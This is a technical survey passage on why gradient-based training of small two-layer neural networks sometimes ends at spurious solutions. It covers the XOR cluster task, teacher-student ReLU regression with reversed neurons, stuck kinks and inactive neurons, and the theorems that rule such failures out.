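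Ben Arous and colleagues calculate that a network of width 4 succeeds with probability $3/32$, or about 9%. Two of the four output weights must start positive and two negative, which has probability $\frac38$. The two positive neurons must then go to different clusters, and so must the two negative ones, each with probability $\frac12$. In the most common failure, one of the four clusters has no neuron, so the network cannot classify a quarter of the inputs.

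As in the two-cluster task, all the stable sets are good classifiers, but the network fails from 29 out of 32 starts. The simulations again used 500 runs at $d=500$ with $\alpha=0.1$. The predicted number of successes is 47, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, and the observed share of successes matched the prediction.

### More neurons, more chances

The rule for a single neuron doesn't depend on the width, so the probability of success at width $N$ is the chance that $N$ balls thrown at random into four bins leave no bin empty. Ben Arous and colleagues write it as a sum over the number of positive output weights. Counting the empty bins gives a shorter form:

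$$P(N)=1-4\left(\tfrac34\right)^N+6\left(\tfrac12\right)^N-4\left(\tfrac14\right)^N.$$

The second term subtracts the chance that a given cluster is empty, once for each cluster. The last two terms correct for draws that leave more than one cluster empty.

| Width $N$ | All four clusters have a neuron | Exactly one has none | Two or more have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% | 56.3% | 34.4% |
| 6 | 38.1% | 52.7% | 9.2% |
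| 8 | 62.3% | 35.4% | 2.3% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 12.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 96.0% | 4.0% | below 0.1% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 1.3% | below 0.1% |

For wide networks the probability of failure is close to $4(\frac34)^N$, so each additional neuron reduces it by about a quarter. It falls below 1% at 21 neurons. Extra neurons help because neurons start with different signs, and a wide network almost certainly contains every combination of signs. They do not help in the designed example of Mei and colleagues, where all the neurons collapse together. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* and other papers prove that wide networks succeed on XOR tasks.

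 That 2026 paper covers Gaussian inputs, many of which lie very close to the boundary between the classes.

Ben Arous and colleagues present their formula as a rigorous example of the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds, roughly, that large networks succeed because they contain many small subnetworks, at least one of which probably starts with weights that let it learn the task on its own. The XOR network fits this description closely, since four neurons with the right signs form a winning ticket. In the low-noise limit, one can identify these neurons before training, and they would succeed without the others.

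The XOR result fits the hypothesis so well because the neurons hardly interact. Other neurons affect how fast a neuron grows and how large it gets, but not which cluster it goes to. In a network where neurons redirect one another during training, a subnetwork that succeeds within the full network might fail when trained alone, so the XOR result is weak evidence for the hypothesis in general.

### Fixing the output signs in advance

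Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, found the same kind of failure in the original XOR task, with four input points and no noise. Their network has $k$ neurons with output weight $+1$ and $k$ with output weight $-1$, and training changes only the hidden weights. They use the hinge loss, $\max(1-yf(x),0)$ with labels $\pm1$, and compute each gradient step from all four points. They prove that at $k=2$ (four neurons), with probability at least 0.75, training ends at a network that misclassifies at least one point.

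This number follows from counting signs. For training to succeed, the two positive neurons must respond to different points of the positive class, and the two negative neurons to different points of the negative class. Each condition holds with probability $\frac12$, so the chance of success is $\frac14$. In the network of Ben Arous and colleagues, the output signs are also random. They come out two positive and two negative with probability $\frac38$, which reduces the chance of success to $\frac{3}{32}$. The agreement suggests that the failure doesn't depend on the loss, the noise of SGD or a high input dimension. For $k>16$, Brutzkus and Globerson prove that training succeeds with probability above 99%.

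The remaining failures from unlucky draws can also be avoided, at least in the low-noise limit, by starting the neurons in mirrored pairs with hidden weights $w$ and $-w$ and the same output weight. The two neurons of a pair then go to opposite clusters of the same class, so one pair with positive output weights and one with negative output weights solve XOR from any draw. This initialization requires no knowledge of $\mu$ or $\nu$.

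Brutzkus and Globerson also study a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an input. Each input is a string of pairs of $\pm1$, and its class is positive if at least one pair is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. In the training set, every positive example contains all four possible pairs, and every negative example contains both $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A network can therefore fit the training set perfectly by detecting only one of the two positive pairs. With four filters, the network reaches zero training error but does not learn the whole rule with probability at least about 69%. With 240 or more filters, it learns the whole rule with probability above 99%.

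The training loss here is as low as it can be, so this is not a spurious solution in the sense used so far. The same shortage of starting directions causes a different failure, which appears only on inputs unlike the training examples.

They also looked for the effect outside XOR, on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 120 filters, sorted the filters into four groups and used the group averages as the starting filters of a small network. The small network did better than one that started from four random filters, and nearly matched the large one. So four filters were almost enough for the task, and the hard part was finding them from a random start.

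### What a constant added to the output would change

Ben Arous and colleagues use networks without offsets. They justify this for XOR by noting that the best boundary is centred at the origin, so a good classifier does not need them. That is true of the final network, but offsets can still affect training.

The failed two-cluster network with both output weights positive outputs $C$ on class 1 and zero on class 0, so a threshold between these values would separate the classes perfectly. If the network also trained a constant $b$, added to its output and starting at zero, the cluster at $\mu$ would push $b$ up at the rate $\frac12\cdot2\alpha=\alpha$, and the neglected cluster would push it down at the rate $\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac14$. Since $\alpha<\frac14$, the quarter-circle would no longer be stationary, and $b$ would fall below zero, giving the neglected cluster the right label.

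In the XOR task, a trainable constant helps if all the clusters without a neuron belong to the same class. If one cluster of each class has no neuron, the network gives both the same output whatever the constant is, so it mislabels at least one of them. At width 4, this happens in 60 of the 256 equally likely assignments. By this calculation, which Ben Arous and colleagues did not test, a trainable constant would reduce the failure rate in the low-noise limit from 91% to about 23%. The same mechanism would still cause failures, but the 91% figure depends heavily on the network having no trainable constant, and most practical networks have one.

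### Counting the clusters a network has found

The curvature of the loss differs between failed and successful runs. *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) studies the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the output weights, computed on test data. Each cluster contributes a term built from the neurons' outputs at its centre. If no neuron responds to a cluster, that cluster's term is close to zero. For tight clusters, the matrix therefore has four eigenvalues that stand out from the rest when an XOR network succeeds, and fewer when it fails.

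They suggest using this count to decide when to stop training. If the data have four clusters and only three eigenvalues stand out, the network has not yet found one of the clusters. This test requires knowing the number of clusters in advance, and it can't show whether the network will ever find the missing one, because a slow run can look the same as a failed one for a while. The signs of the initial weights are more informative about whether it will, because in the low-noise limit they determine the outcome before training begins.

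## Spurious solutions in ReLU networks of finite width

ReLU networks also have spurious solutions on data as plain as Gaussian noise, but most of what is known about them comes from regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. In the usual set-up, a fixed network with $M$ neurons, the *teacher*, computes the target for each input, and a *student* network with $N$ neurons learns to reproduce it:

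$$f_*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma(\langle v_j,x\rangle),\qquad f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle),\qquad R=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-f_*(x))^2\bigr].$$

All output weights equal 1, there are no offsets, and the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. A student at least as wide as its teacher can reproduce it exactly, so $R_*=0$. If training settles at a positive risk, the solution is therefore spurious.

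These results are relevant to classifiers because a classifier trained with the square loss, like the one Mei and colleagues designed, performs regression on the labels $\pm1$. Its neurons receive the same kind of correction as neurons in a regression network, so a mechanism that leaves ReLU neurons without a useful correction can occur in a classifier too. The failure rates may not be the same, since they depend on the teacher and the inputs. A positive risk also need not mean that any input is misclassified.

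### Neurons that point the wrong way

Huang and colleagues study this problem for teachers whose weight vectors $v_j$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. As in the XOR task, a few summary statistics describe training. Here they are the inner products among the student's weight vectors and between them and the teacher's. The equations for the stationary points are exact for every input dimension. The attracting solutions fall into families that differ in how many student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match.

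A neuron can stay reversed because its error is linear, and other neurons can help to correct it. A ReLU is the sum of a linear part and a symmetric part, $\sigma(z)=\frac12z+\frac12|z|$, and a reversed neuron outputs $\sigma(-z)=-\frac12z+\frac12|z|$. The symmetric part is unchanged, so the whole error is $-z$.

Suppose $M=N=17$, the first neuron is reversed so that $w_1=-v_1$, and the others match the teacher. The risk is then 0.5. Adding $\frac{2}{17}v_1$ to each of the other 16 weight vectors lowers it to about 0.03. Each of these neurons is active on half of the inputs, so together they add about $0.94\,\langle v_1,x\rangle$ on average, which cancels most of the error. Changing only $w_1$ to $v_1$ would then raise the risk to about 0.47, because the other neurons' correction would become an error.

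Huang and colleagues use *compensation* to describe how the correctly aligned neurons adjust until the gradient no longer turns the reversed one. Each additional reversed neuron requires more compensation, and beyond a certain number the arrangement becomes unstable.

Their runs with other activations fit this explanation. Reversed neurons also appeared with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. A few runs with the error function, an S-shaped activation, produced none. The error function is odd, so it has no symmetric part, and a reversed neuron would get its entire output wrong. Training the output weights as well made almost no difference when student and teacher had the same width.

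To test whether a spurious solution was stable, Huang and colleagues added small Gaussian noise to its weights and resumed training. With $N=M$, the network returned to the same solution. This is numerical evidence of stability rather than a proof, but the usual proof from second derivatives is awkward for ReLU because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

The link to one-pass SGD requires small steps. The equations for SGD contain an extra noise term, proportional to the square of the step size, that vanishes if the step size tends to zero as $d$ grows. At a fixed step size, the term remains at a spurious solution because the network still has error there. SGD with large steps might therefore escape or settle elsewhere.

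### How often training ends there

Huang and colleagues solved the limiting equations from 10,000 random starting points for a teacher with 17 neurons. The final risks formed narrow bands close to the values calculated for each family.

| Reversed neurons at the end | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero risk) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
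| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |
| Other outcomes | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

By this count, training fails from 86.9% of starts at width 17, 40.7% at width 18 and 0.4% at width 19. The width-17 figure is reliable, since the paper's other counts are within 0.2 percentage points of it. At width 18, however, the failure rate is 35.8% in one other count and 42.5% in another, and at width 19 it is 22.5% in a comparison of training methods. Chance would shift these figures by only about half a percentage point, so the runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their length or the threshold for success.

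For width 19, the low figure is more credible. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) ran ordinary gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for every pair of widths up to 20, and found no spurious minimum when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher. That result would be practically impossible if the failure rate were 22.5%.

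The first extra neuron eliminates the family with one reversed neuron, but families with two or more remain. In the remaining solutions, the extra neuron has nonzero weights and contributes to the compensation. Adding a silent or duplicated neuron to a solution of the narrower network, the construction that Ding and colleagues analyse, does not produce these solutions. A stability test on the narrower network's solutions would therefore miss them.

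Failure also becomes more common as the teacher grows, even if the student grows with it. The percentages below are the share of runs that ended at a spurious solution, again out of 10,000 starts.

| Teacher width $M$ | Student width $M$ | Student width $M+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 54.6% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 82.5% | 28.6% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |

Up to 6% of the runs in the last column had not settled. One spare neuron is almost always enough for a teacher with 8 neurons, but about half of the runs still get stuck for a teacher with 19. The XOR formula gives failure rates that fall as the network gets wider, but the task there stays the same.

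All these runs solve equations for the averages instead of training on samples. Huang and colleagues also solved the equations starting from the weights of actual networks with 196, 392 and 784 input coordinates. The bands of final risks widened, most at 196 coordinates, but stayed centred on the predicted values.

### Existence and the chance of arrival

Safran and Shamir were the first to prove that this problem has spurious minima. Several earlier papers had tried to show that it has none, since the inputs are Gaussian and the student can represent the target exactly. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped at a positive risk, then used a computer to verify, with guaranteed precision, that a true local minimum was nearby.

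Suppose that at the final weights $\theta$ the gradient has length at most $\epsilon$, the smallest curvature is $\lambda>0$, and the third derivatives are at most $B$ nearby. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then gives a risk of at least

$$R(\theta)-\epsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, there is a distance $t$ at which this exceeds $R(\theta)$ in every direction. The risk is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. Since the risk at the centre is well above zero and cannot change much within the sphere, this minimum is spurious.

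Safran and Shamir verified spurious local minima for every width from 6 to 20 when the student and teacher had the same width ($M=N$), and for most teachers with 8 to 19 neurons when the student had one more. They found none below width 6. The minima also exist for nearly all teachers with random weight vectors if $d$ is large enough, because such vectors are almost perpendicular.

They treated the existence of a minimum and the probability of reaching it as separate questions, a distinction that matters even more for later results. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that one or two extra neurons turn several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima into saddles. However, extra neurons do not always remove spurious minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* gives an example that persists at every student width from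 three upwards, although the teacher has only three neurons and two input coordinates, and all output weights are positive. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

Extra neurons may not help there because they can duplicate existing ones. For students with positive output weights and two input coordinates, the same paper proves that the neurons at any stationary point have at most $2M$ distinct directions, so even a student with a thousand neurons would have at most six for this teacher. The theorem establishes only that the bad minimum exists, not how often random weights lead to it.

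The paper also supports the account of reversed neurons. It shows that the risk is the sum of two parts, one from the symmetric functions $\frac12|z|$ and one from the linear functions. With output weights of 1, the linear part is

$$\tfrac18\Bigl\|\sum_i w_i-\sum_j v_j\Bigr\|^2.$$

A skip connection, which adds a trainable linear term $\langle b,x\rangle$ to the output, lets the network correct this part without adjusting its neurons. The paper proves that this removes every spurious minimum with non-negative output weights if the teacher's directions lie in a plane and $N\ge M$. It does not prove this for 17 perpendicular directions.

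The smallest case is much more favourable. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher and a student with two neurons each, where the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. They prove that every stationary point with both student weight vectors nonzero is either a perfect copy of the teacher or a saddle. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, reaches the teacher from almost every starting point. One of the saddles has a reversed neuron, and it is unstable because only one other neuron can compensate.

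Training can still look stuck for a while. From small weights, both neurons typically turn towards the direction midway between the teacher's two neurons and approach a saddle, where the risk is about 0.089 for perpendicular teacher neurons. Li and colleagues show that, under suitable starting conditions, the time the neurons then take to separate grows only with the logarithm of $d$. This plateau is temporary, unlike the bands that Huang and colleagues found.

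These results do not contradict each other, because their assumptions differ. The guarantee for two neurons depends on the teacher's width and on the angle. The planar example does not conflict with the searches that found no bad minima below width 6, because those searches used perpendicular teacher neurons, and three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. A minimum can also persist at every width while the failure rate falls, since few random starts may lead to it.

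Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) give one reason why wide networks might avoid bad minima. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, they prove that once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting within a given distance of a global minimum grows with width. This explanation is partial, because a successful run may start far from any global minimum, and the result does not measure basins of attraction.

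### One filter and two outcomes

In some networks, the signs of the starting weights decide between a good and a bad minimum, much as in the XOR task. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, study a convolutional network with a single filter $w$ and inputs that consist of $N$ separate parts, $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(\langle w,x^{(i)}\rangle).$$

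The inputs are Gaussian, and a teacher network of the same form, with weights $w^*$ and $a^*$, generates the targets. Training adjusts both $a$ and the direction of the filter $w$. The gradient pushes $w$ towards $w^*$ if $\langle a,a^*\rangle$ is positive and away from it if negative. Training can therefore converge with the filter either aligned with the teacher's or pointing in the opposite direction.

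If the teacher's output weights sum to zero, their formulas show that the bad solution has $w$ opposite to $w^*$ and $a=-a^*/(\pi-1)$. Since $-\sigma(-z)=\frac12z-\frac12|z|$, these two reversals together give the linear part the right sign but the symmetric part the wrong one. In the earlier case of reversed neurons, the linear part had the wrong sign. The bad solution's risk is only about 22% lower than that of a network that always outputs zero.

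Du and colleagues draw random starting weights $(w,a)$ and consider the four versions $(\pm w,\pm a)$. At least one leads to the good solution. If the sum of the teacher's output weights is small enough compared with their overall size, then with high probability another leads to the bad one. The four versions are equally likely, so each outcome has a probability of roughly a quarter or more. A practical remedy is therefore to train from all four and keep the best result.

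In simulations with 5,000 starts per setting, the success rate depended on the ratio

$$S=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i^*\bigr)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^*)^2}.$$

At $S=0$, half of the starts succeeded at every width tested. At $N=25$, the success rate rose to 73% for $S=4$ and 100% for $S=9$, but at $N=100$ it was only 57% and 63%. A large sum helps because it increases $\langle a,a^*\rangle$ early in training, which can turn a bad sign into a good one. Unlike in XOR, more hidden units do not help here, because they all share the same filter and so provide no new directions to start from.

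### Neurons that start inactive

In all the teacher-student problems so far, every neuron with nonzero weights responds to half of the inputs, because the inputs are symmetric around zero and the neurons have no offsets. With offsets, a ReLU neuron can start with $\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i<0$ for every input in the data. Its slope is then always zero, so training never changes its weights or offset.

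Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, use such neurons to prove that the probability of training never reaching the global minimum of the *empirical risk*, the average loss on a given data set, tends to one as the network's width or depth grows. Their theorem covers SGD and several variants, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. It assumes bounded, distinct inputs and normally distributed initial weights.

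A very wide network almost certainly starts with several inactive neurons. Gradient descent cannot change their weights, although different weights could reduce the remaining error. The theorem must also assume that the lowest empirical risk is almost certainly positive, because if the active neurons could fit all the data exactly, the inactive ones could not reduce the error any further.

The share of inactive neurons depends heavily on the input dimension. For a single input between $-1$ and $1$, with $w_i$ and $b_i$ drawn from the same normal distribution, a neuron is inactive on the whole interval if $b_i<-|w_i|$, which has probability $\frac14$. For ten inputs, each in this range, the probability that a neuron is inactive throughout is below 1 in 70,000, so most networks with a thousand neurons would have no inactive neurons. Real data may fill only part of this range and leave more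 neurons inactive.

Missing the global minimum is also a much weaker condition than failure as defined at the start. As Do and colleagues stress, training may still reach a risk very close to the best one. Their theorem rules out finding the exact minimum as an explanation for the success of SGD, but it gives no lower bound on the gap to the best risk that would imply poor performance.

### Kinks that never reach the data

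A network can fail badly even when all its neurons are active. Holzmüller (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks*, analyses a ReLU network with one input,

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(w_ix+b_i),$$

trained by gradient descent on the square loss. Each neuron bends the graph of $f$ at its *kink*, the point $x=-b_i/w_i$. In a common initialisation all offsets start at zero, which puts every kink at $x=0$. The initial graph therefore consists of two straight lines that meet there. To fit anything more complicated, some kinks have to move out among the data points.

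Under certain conditions, the kinks move too slowly to reach the data. Until a kink reaches a data point, the network's output on the data depends only on the slope and intercept of the line on each side of zero. The slopes adjust at a rate proportional to $N$, because small changes in many output weights add up, while the intercepts adjust at a rate that does not grow with $N$. If the best-fitting line on each side passes through the origin, the network only has to adjust its slopes. It reaches these lines quickly, after which the gradient is nearly zero and the kinks stop.

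This outcome becomes more likely as the network gets wider. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) shows that in the simplest case the hidden weights and offsets change by only about $N^{-3/2}$ during training. For any neuron's kink to cross a data point, $w_ix+b_i$ would have to change by at least about $1/N$ at that point, which is much more. The probability of any crossing therefore tends to zero as $N$ grows, roughly like $1/\sqrt N$.

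Their example has six data points, $(-3,-1)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,-2)$ and $(3,1)$. The best-fitting line for the points on each side of $x=0$ is $y=0$, so the trained network tends toward zero output at all six points. Six neurons can fit the data exactly, yet half the mean squared error stays at 1 or above with high probability. Longer training does not help, and the result also holds for networks with far more neurons than data points.

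The theorem also applies to classification with the square loss. For example, suppose the points $x=\pm1,\pm4$ have label $+1$ and the points $x=\pm2,\pm3$ have label $-1$. The best line on each side is again $y=0$, so the same result applies. As long as the network is a straight line on each side, it changes sign at most once there, so it misclassifies at least one of the four points on that side. Six neurons with kinks at $\pm1$, $\pm2$ and $\pm3$ would classify all eight points correctly.

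The conditions are restrictive. The data must stay away from zero, the step size must shrink at least like $1/N$, and the best lines must pass through or very near the origin. Most data sets do not satisfy the last condition by chance, but Holzmüller and Steinwart show that adding three suitable points makes any one-dimensional data set without a point at zero satisfy it. The proof also extends to multidimensional inputs if the data lie on a line through the origin.

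The proof covers gradient descent on the full data set, not SGD. In Holzmüller's simulations, the probability of a crossing already declined as predicted at widths of 16 to 2,048 neurons, and SGD behaved similarly. The prediction is therefore relevant to SGD, though its support there comes from simulations rather than a proof. An obvious remedy is to choose initial offsets that place the kinks at random positions among the data.

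## Conditions under which failure is ruled out

Several theorems rule out failure for whole classes of starting weights. They show that if the task, the network and the starting weights meet certain conditions, training does not end at a bad stationary point, although such points may still exist. In every failure described so far, at least one condition of each theorem is not met, and it is often possible to work out which unmet condition is responsible.

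### Monotone activations on the two Gaussian clouds

Theorem 1 of Mei and colleagues covers the task with two concentric Gaussian clouds. It has four main premises:

- The activation is bounded and never decreases. A neuron's mean output $q(s)$ rises strictly with $s$, from below $-1$ at $s=0$ to above $1$ for large $s$. A further condition is that the ratio of $q'((1-\Delta)r)$ to $q'((1+\Delta)r)$ increases with $r$.
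- The starting weight vectors have no preferred direction, and their lengths have a bounded density.
- The starting risk, computed for infinite $d$, is below 1.
- The dimension $d$ is large enough, $N$ is at least a fixed multiple of $d$, and the step size is at most a fixed multiple of $1/d$.

Under these conditions, for any tolerance there is a training time $T$ such that, with high probability, SGD stays within that tolerance of the lowest possible risk from $T$ to $10T$. At the largest permitted step size, SGD needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, however many neurons the network has. Theorem 2 extends the result to clouds that differ only within a subspace whose dimension is a fixed fraction of $d$.

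The proof shows what each premise does. With $m_+$ and $m_-$ again the mean outputs in the wide and the narrow class, the slope of the surface at length $r$ is

$$\partial_r\psi=\tfrac12(m_+-1)\,q_+'(r)+\tfrac12(m_-+1)\,q_-'(r).$$

Both derivatives are positive for a monotone activation. If the errors $m_+-1$ and $m_-+1$ have the same sign, the surface therefore slopes in the same direction at every length, and neurons can be stationary only at length zero or at infinity. A network made up of such neurons has the same mean output $c$ in both classes, so its risk is $1+c^2$, which is at least 1. Since the limiting dynamics never raise the risk, a network that starts with risk below 1 cannot end in this state.

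If the errors have opposite signs, the condition on the ratio allows at most one stationary point at a positive, finite length. That point is either a minimum, where neurons collect, or a maximum, where a bounded density cannot settle. The only remaining outcomes are that the neurons all reach the best common length, when $\Delta$ is below the threshold of about 0.47, or that the risk reaches zero, when $\Delta$ is above it.

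Both runs with the designed activation break the first premise, because the activation has a dip, and the third, because the starting risk is too high (about 8.0 in the run that fails and 6.8 in the run that succeeds). Since one of these runs succeeds anyway, the premises are sufficient but not necessary. The runs with the original, monotone activation that came close to the lowest risk also broke the third premise. They started from $\kappa=0.4$, which for large $d$ gives a risk of about 4.3 at $\Delta=0.8$ and more at smaller $\Delta$. At $\Delta=0.5$, starting with weights of common length 1 gives a risk of 1.03 and length 1.5 gives 0.11, so the third premise roughly amounts to starting with weights of a suitable length.

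A high starting risk seems harmless when the activation is monotone, so of the two premises the designed network breaks, monotonicity is the one that matters. If training with a monotone activation settled at a constant output below $-1$, both errors would be negative, so every neuron would keep growing and the output would rise towards $q(\infty)$, which is above 1. This contradicts the assumption that training had settled. When the activation has a dip, the same errors shrink short weight vectors, which is how the designed network collapses.

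The second premise fits ordinary Gaussian weights less well than it seems to. The theorem fixes the distribution of lengths and then requires $d$ to be large enough for that distribution. But the lengths of Gaussian weights with variance $\kappa^2/d$ cluster more tightly around $\kappa$ as $d$ grows, so the required dimension may grow too.

### Adding noise to every step

For a guarantee that does not depend on the task, Mei and colleagues change the algorithm. At each step they also shrink all weights by a factor $1-2\lambda s_k$ and add Gaussian noise to every weight, with variance proportional to $s_k/\beta$. A large $\beta$ means weak noise. In the mean-field limit, the density then obeys

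$$\partial_t\rho_t=2\xi(t)\,\nabla\cdot\Bigl(\rho_t\,\nabla\bigl[\Psi_\lambda(\theta;\rho_t)+\tfrac1\beta\log\rho_t(\theta)\bigr]\Bigr),\qquad \Psi_\lambda=\Psi+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The term with the logarithm describes diffusion, which moves neurons from crowded regions to emptier ones.

Without noise, a density is stationary if $\Psi$ is level wherever there are neurons, and separate groups can rest at different heights. With noise, the whole expression in square brackets has to be level wherever there are neurons. Diffusion puts some neurons everywhere, so the expression must have the same value throughout weight space, which gives

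$$\rho_*(\theta)\propto e^{-\beta\Psi_\lambda(\theta;\rho_*)}.$$

Neurons leak across every ridge until the groups on either side are in balance. This is also the condition for minimising

$$\tfrac12R(\rho)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\int\|\theta\|^2\rho(d\theta)+\tfrac1\beta\int\rho\log\rho\,d\theta.$$

The last term makes this quantity strictly convex in $\rho$, so it has only one minimiser, which is also the only stationary density. By Theorem 4, the density converges to this minimiser from any start at which the quantity is finite. The penalty $\lambda$ must be positive because, with a bounded $\Psi$, the neurons would otherwise diffuse without limit.

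Noisy gradient descent can take a very long time to converge. Noise of strength $1/\beta$ raises the final risk by up to a multiple of $D/\beta$, where $D$ is the number of weights per neuron, so keeping this increase small requires $\beta$ to grow in proportion to $D$. But a particle driven by weak noise typically needs a time of order $e^{\beta h}$ to cross a ridge of height $h$, so the time $T$ can grow exponentially with $D$. Mei and colleagues expect $T=e^{O(D)}$ in general from their proof, and they note that one can construct examples where $T$ is constant and others where it is exponential. For 320 weights per neuron, $e^D$ is about $10^{139}$.

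Theorem 5 extends the result to actual noisy SGD. Its training time $T$ does not depend on the number of neurons $N$, but $N$ must be at least of order $De^{C_0T}$ for some constant $C_0$. If $T$ is exponential in $D$, the required width is doubly exponential in $D$. The theorem is therefore a strong statement about the limit, but it gives little assurance for a network that anyone could train, unless symmetry reduces $D$ to a small number.

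The theorems' main premise is that independent noise is added to the weights, and ordinary SGD adds none. The randomness from sampling examples is not a substitute, because in the task with two tight clusters it never changes the sign of a failed network's output weights, whereas independent noise eventually would. The theorems also require each neuron's output to be bounded, which excludes networks with unrestricted trainable output weights.

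### Escape through the output weights

Trainable output weights lead to another guarantee, which needs no added noise. Write $u=(w,b)$ for a neuron's hidden weights and offset. For the square loss, the potential is then

$$\Psi(a,u;\rho)=a\,h_\rho(u),\qquad h_\rho(u)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x;\rho))\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle+b)\bigr].$$

If $h_\rho$ differs from zero anywhere, an output weight of the right sign and sufficient size makes $\Psi$ as low as one likes. By the optimality condition, $\rho$ is therefore optimal exactly when $h_\rho$ is zero everywhere. With $\xi=\frac12$, each neuron moves according to

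$$\dot a=-h_\rho(u),\qquad \dot u=-a\,\nabla h_\rho(u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{a^2}{2}=-\Psi(a,u;\rho).$$

An output weight thus grows in size for as long as its neuron has negative potential.

Chizat and Bach turned this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose training converges to a density that is not optimal. Then $h$ is nonzero somewhere, say below $-\eta$ on some region, and it barely changes once the density is close to its limit. Consider the neurons in that region with positive output weights. Their output weights grow at a rate of at least about $\eta/2$. Because $a$ is positive, their hidden weights move downhill on $h$ and stay in the region. If these neurons make up any positive share of the network, the average of $a^2$ grows without bound, which is impossible if the density converges. (If $h$ is positive instead, the same argument works with negative output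 weights.)

An initial density of neurons that covers the whole weight space provides the necessary share. The dynamics move neurons continuously and reversibly, so the density still covers the whole space at every finite time.

The invented example with two peaks shows how negative output weights remove the trap. A neuron at the bottom of the dip outputs the wrong label if its output weight is $1$, but the correct one if it is $-1$. When the network is stuck at zero output, neurons with negative output weights just to the right of the left-hand peak move into the dip, and their output weights become more negative. This brings the network's output closer to the labels without any of these neurons having to cross a peak or the dip.

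Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, call the set of weights behind such a contradiction an *escape region* and construct one for a wider range of activations. Their results cover both the square loss and cross-entropy. They construct the regions in three ways:

- For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, and a network with a single output, the region is the one described above. The slope of $h$ fades at large hidden weights, where a small change in $h$ could reverse it. Petit and colleagues add an assumption that prevents this, and so correct a step in the proof by Chizat and Bach.
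- For GELU, SiLU and other activations that are nearly linear far from zero, the region contains neurons whose output and hidden weights are both large. The two then reinforce each other and grow exponentially. This construction requires the inputs to have a density.
- For smooth activations more generally, the region surrounds a peak of $h^2$ with nonzero curvature. This works for a finite set of inputs too, but one has to assume that such a peak exists.

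The first two constructions also assume that some nonzero level of $h$, or of its limit at large weights, has no point where the slope is zero. Otherwise neurons might leave the region. For most smooth functions almost every level meets this condition, but nobody has shown how to check it for the functions that arise in training.

A larger gap is that these theorems assume convergence. They prove that if the density and its mean squared weights converge, the limit is a global minimum. But under cross-entropy without a penalty, no global minimum exists when the inputs fully determine the labels and the network can approximate those labels arbitrarily well, because the loss approaches zero only as the output grows without limit. In this case, the theorems imply only that the density and its mean squared weights do not both converge.

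Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks*, weakens this assumption by considering whether the surface $\Psi$ converges, instead of the density. For ReLU neurons that start in all directions with $a^2\le\|w\|^2+b^2$, and for sufficiently smooth data distributions, he proves that the risk tends to the lowest value any classifier can reach if and only if $\Psi$ converges to a single limit. That limit must be zero, because otherwise the mean squared weights would grow exponentially, and he shows that they grow more slowly than linearly. Training can therefore fail in this setting only if the error keeps changing forever. The proof again needs a condition on the levels of the limit. Wojtowytsch verifies this condition for two input coordinates, but it can fail in certain cases with eight or more.

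The known failures fall outside these guarantees for different reasons.

| Failure | Missing premise |
|---|---|
| Designed activation of Mei and colleagues | Output weights are fixed at 1 and there are no offsets |
| Missed clusters in the networks of Ben Arous and colleagues | Two or four neurons cannot cover the space of weights |
| Reversed neurons found by Huang and colleagues | The width is finite; training the output weights barely helps |
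| Planar ReLU example with a bad minimum at large widths | A start near the minimum covers only a few directions |
| Single reversed filter of Du and colleagues | All hidden units share one filter |
| Stuck kinks of Holzmüller and Steinwart | All offsets start at zero, and neurons barely move as the width grows |

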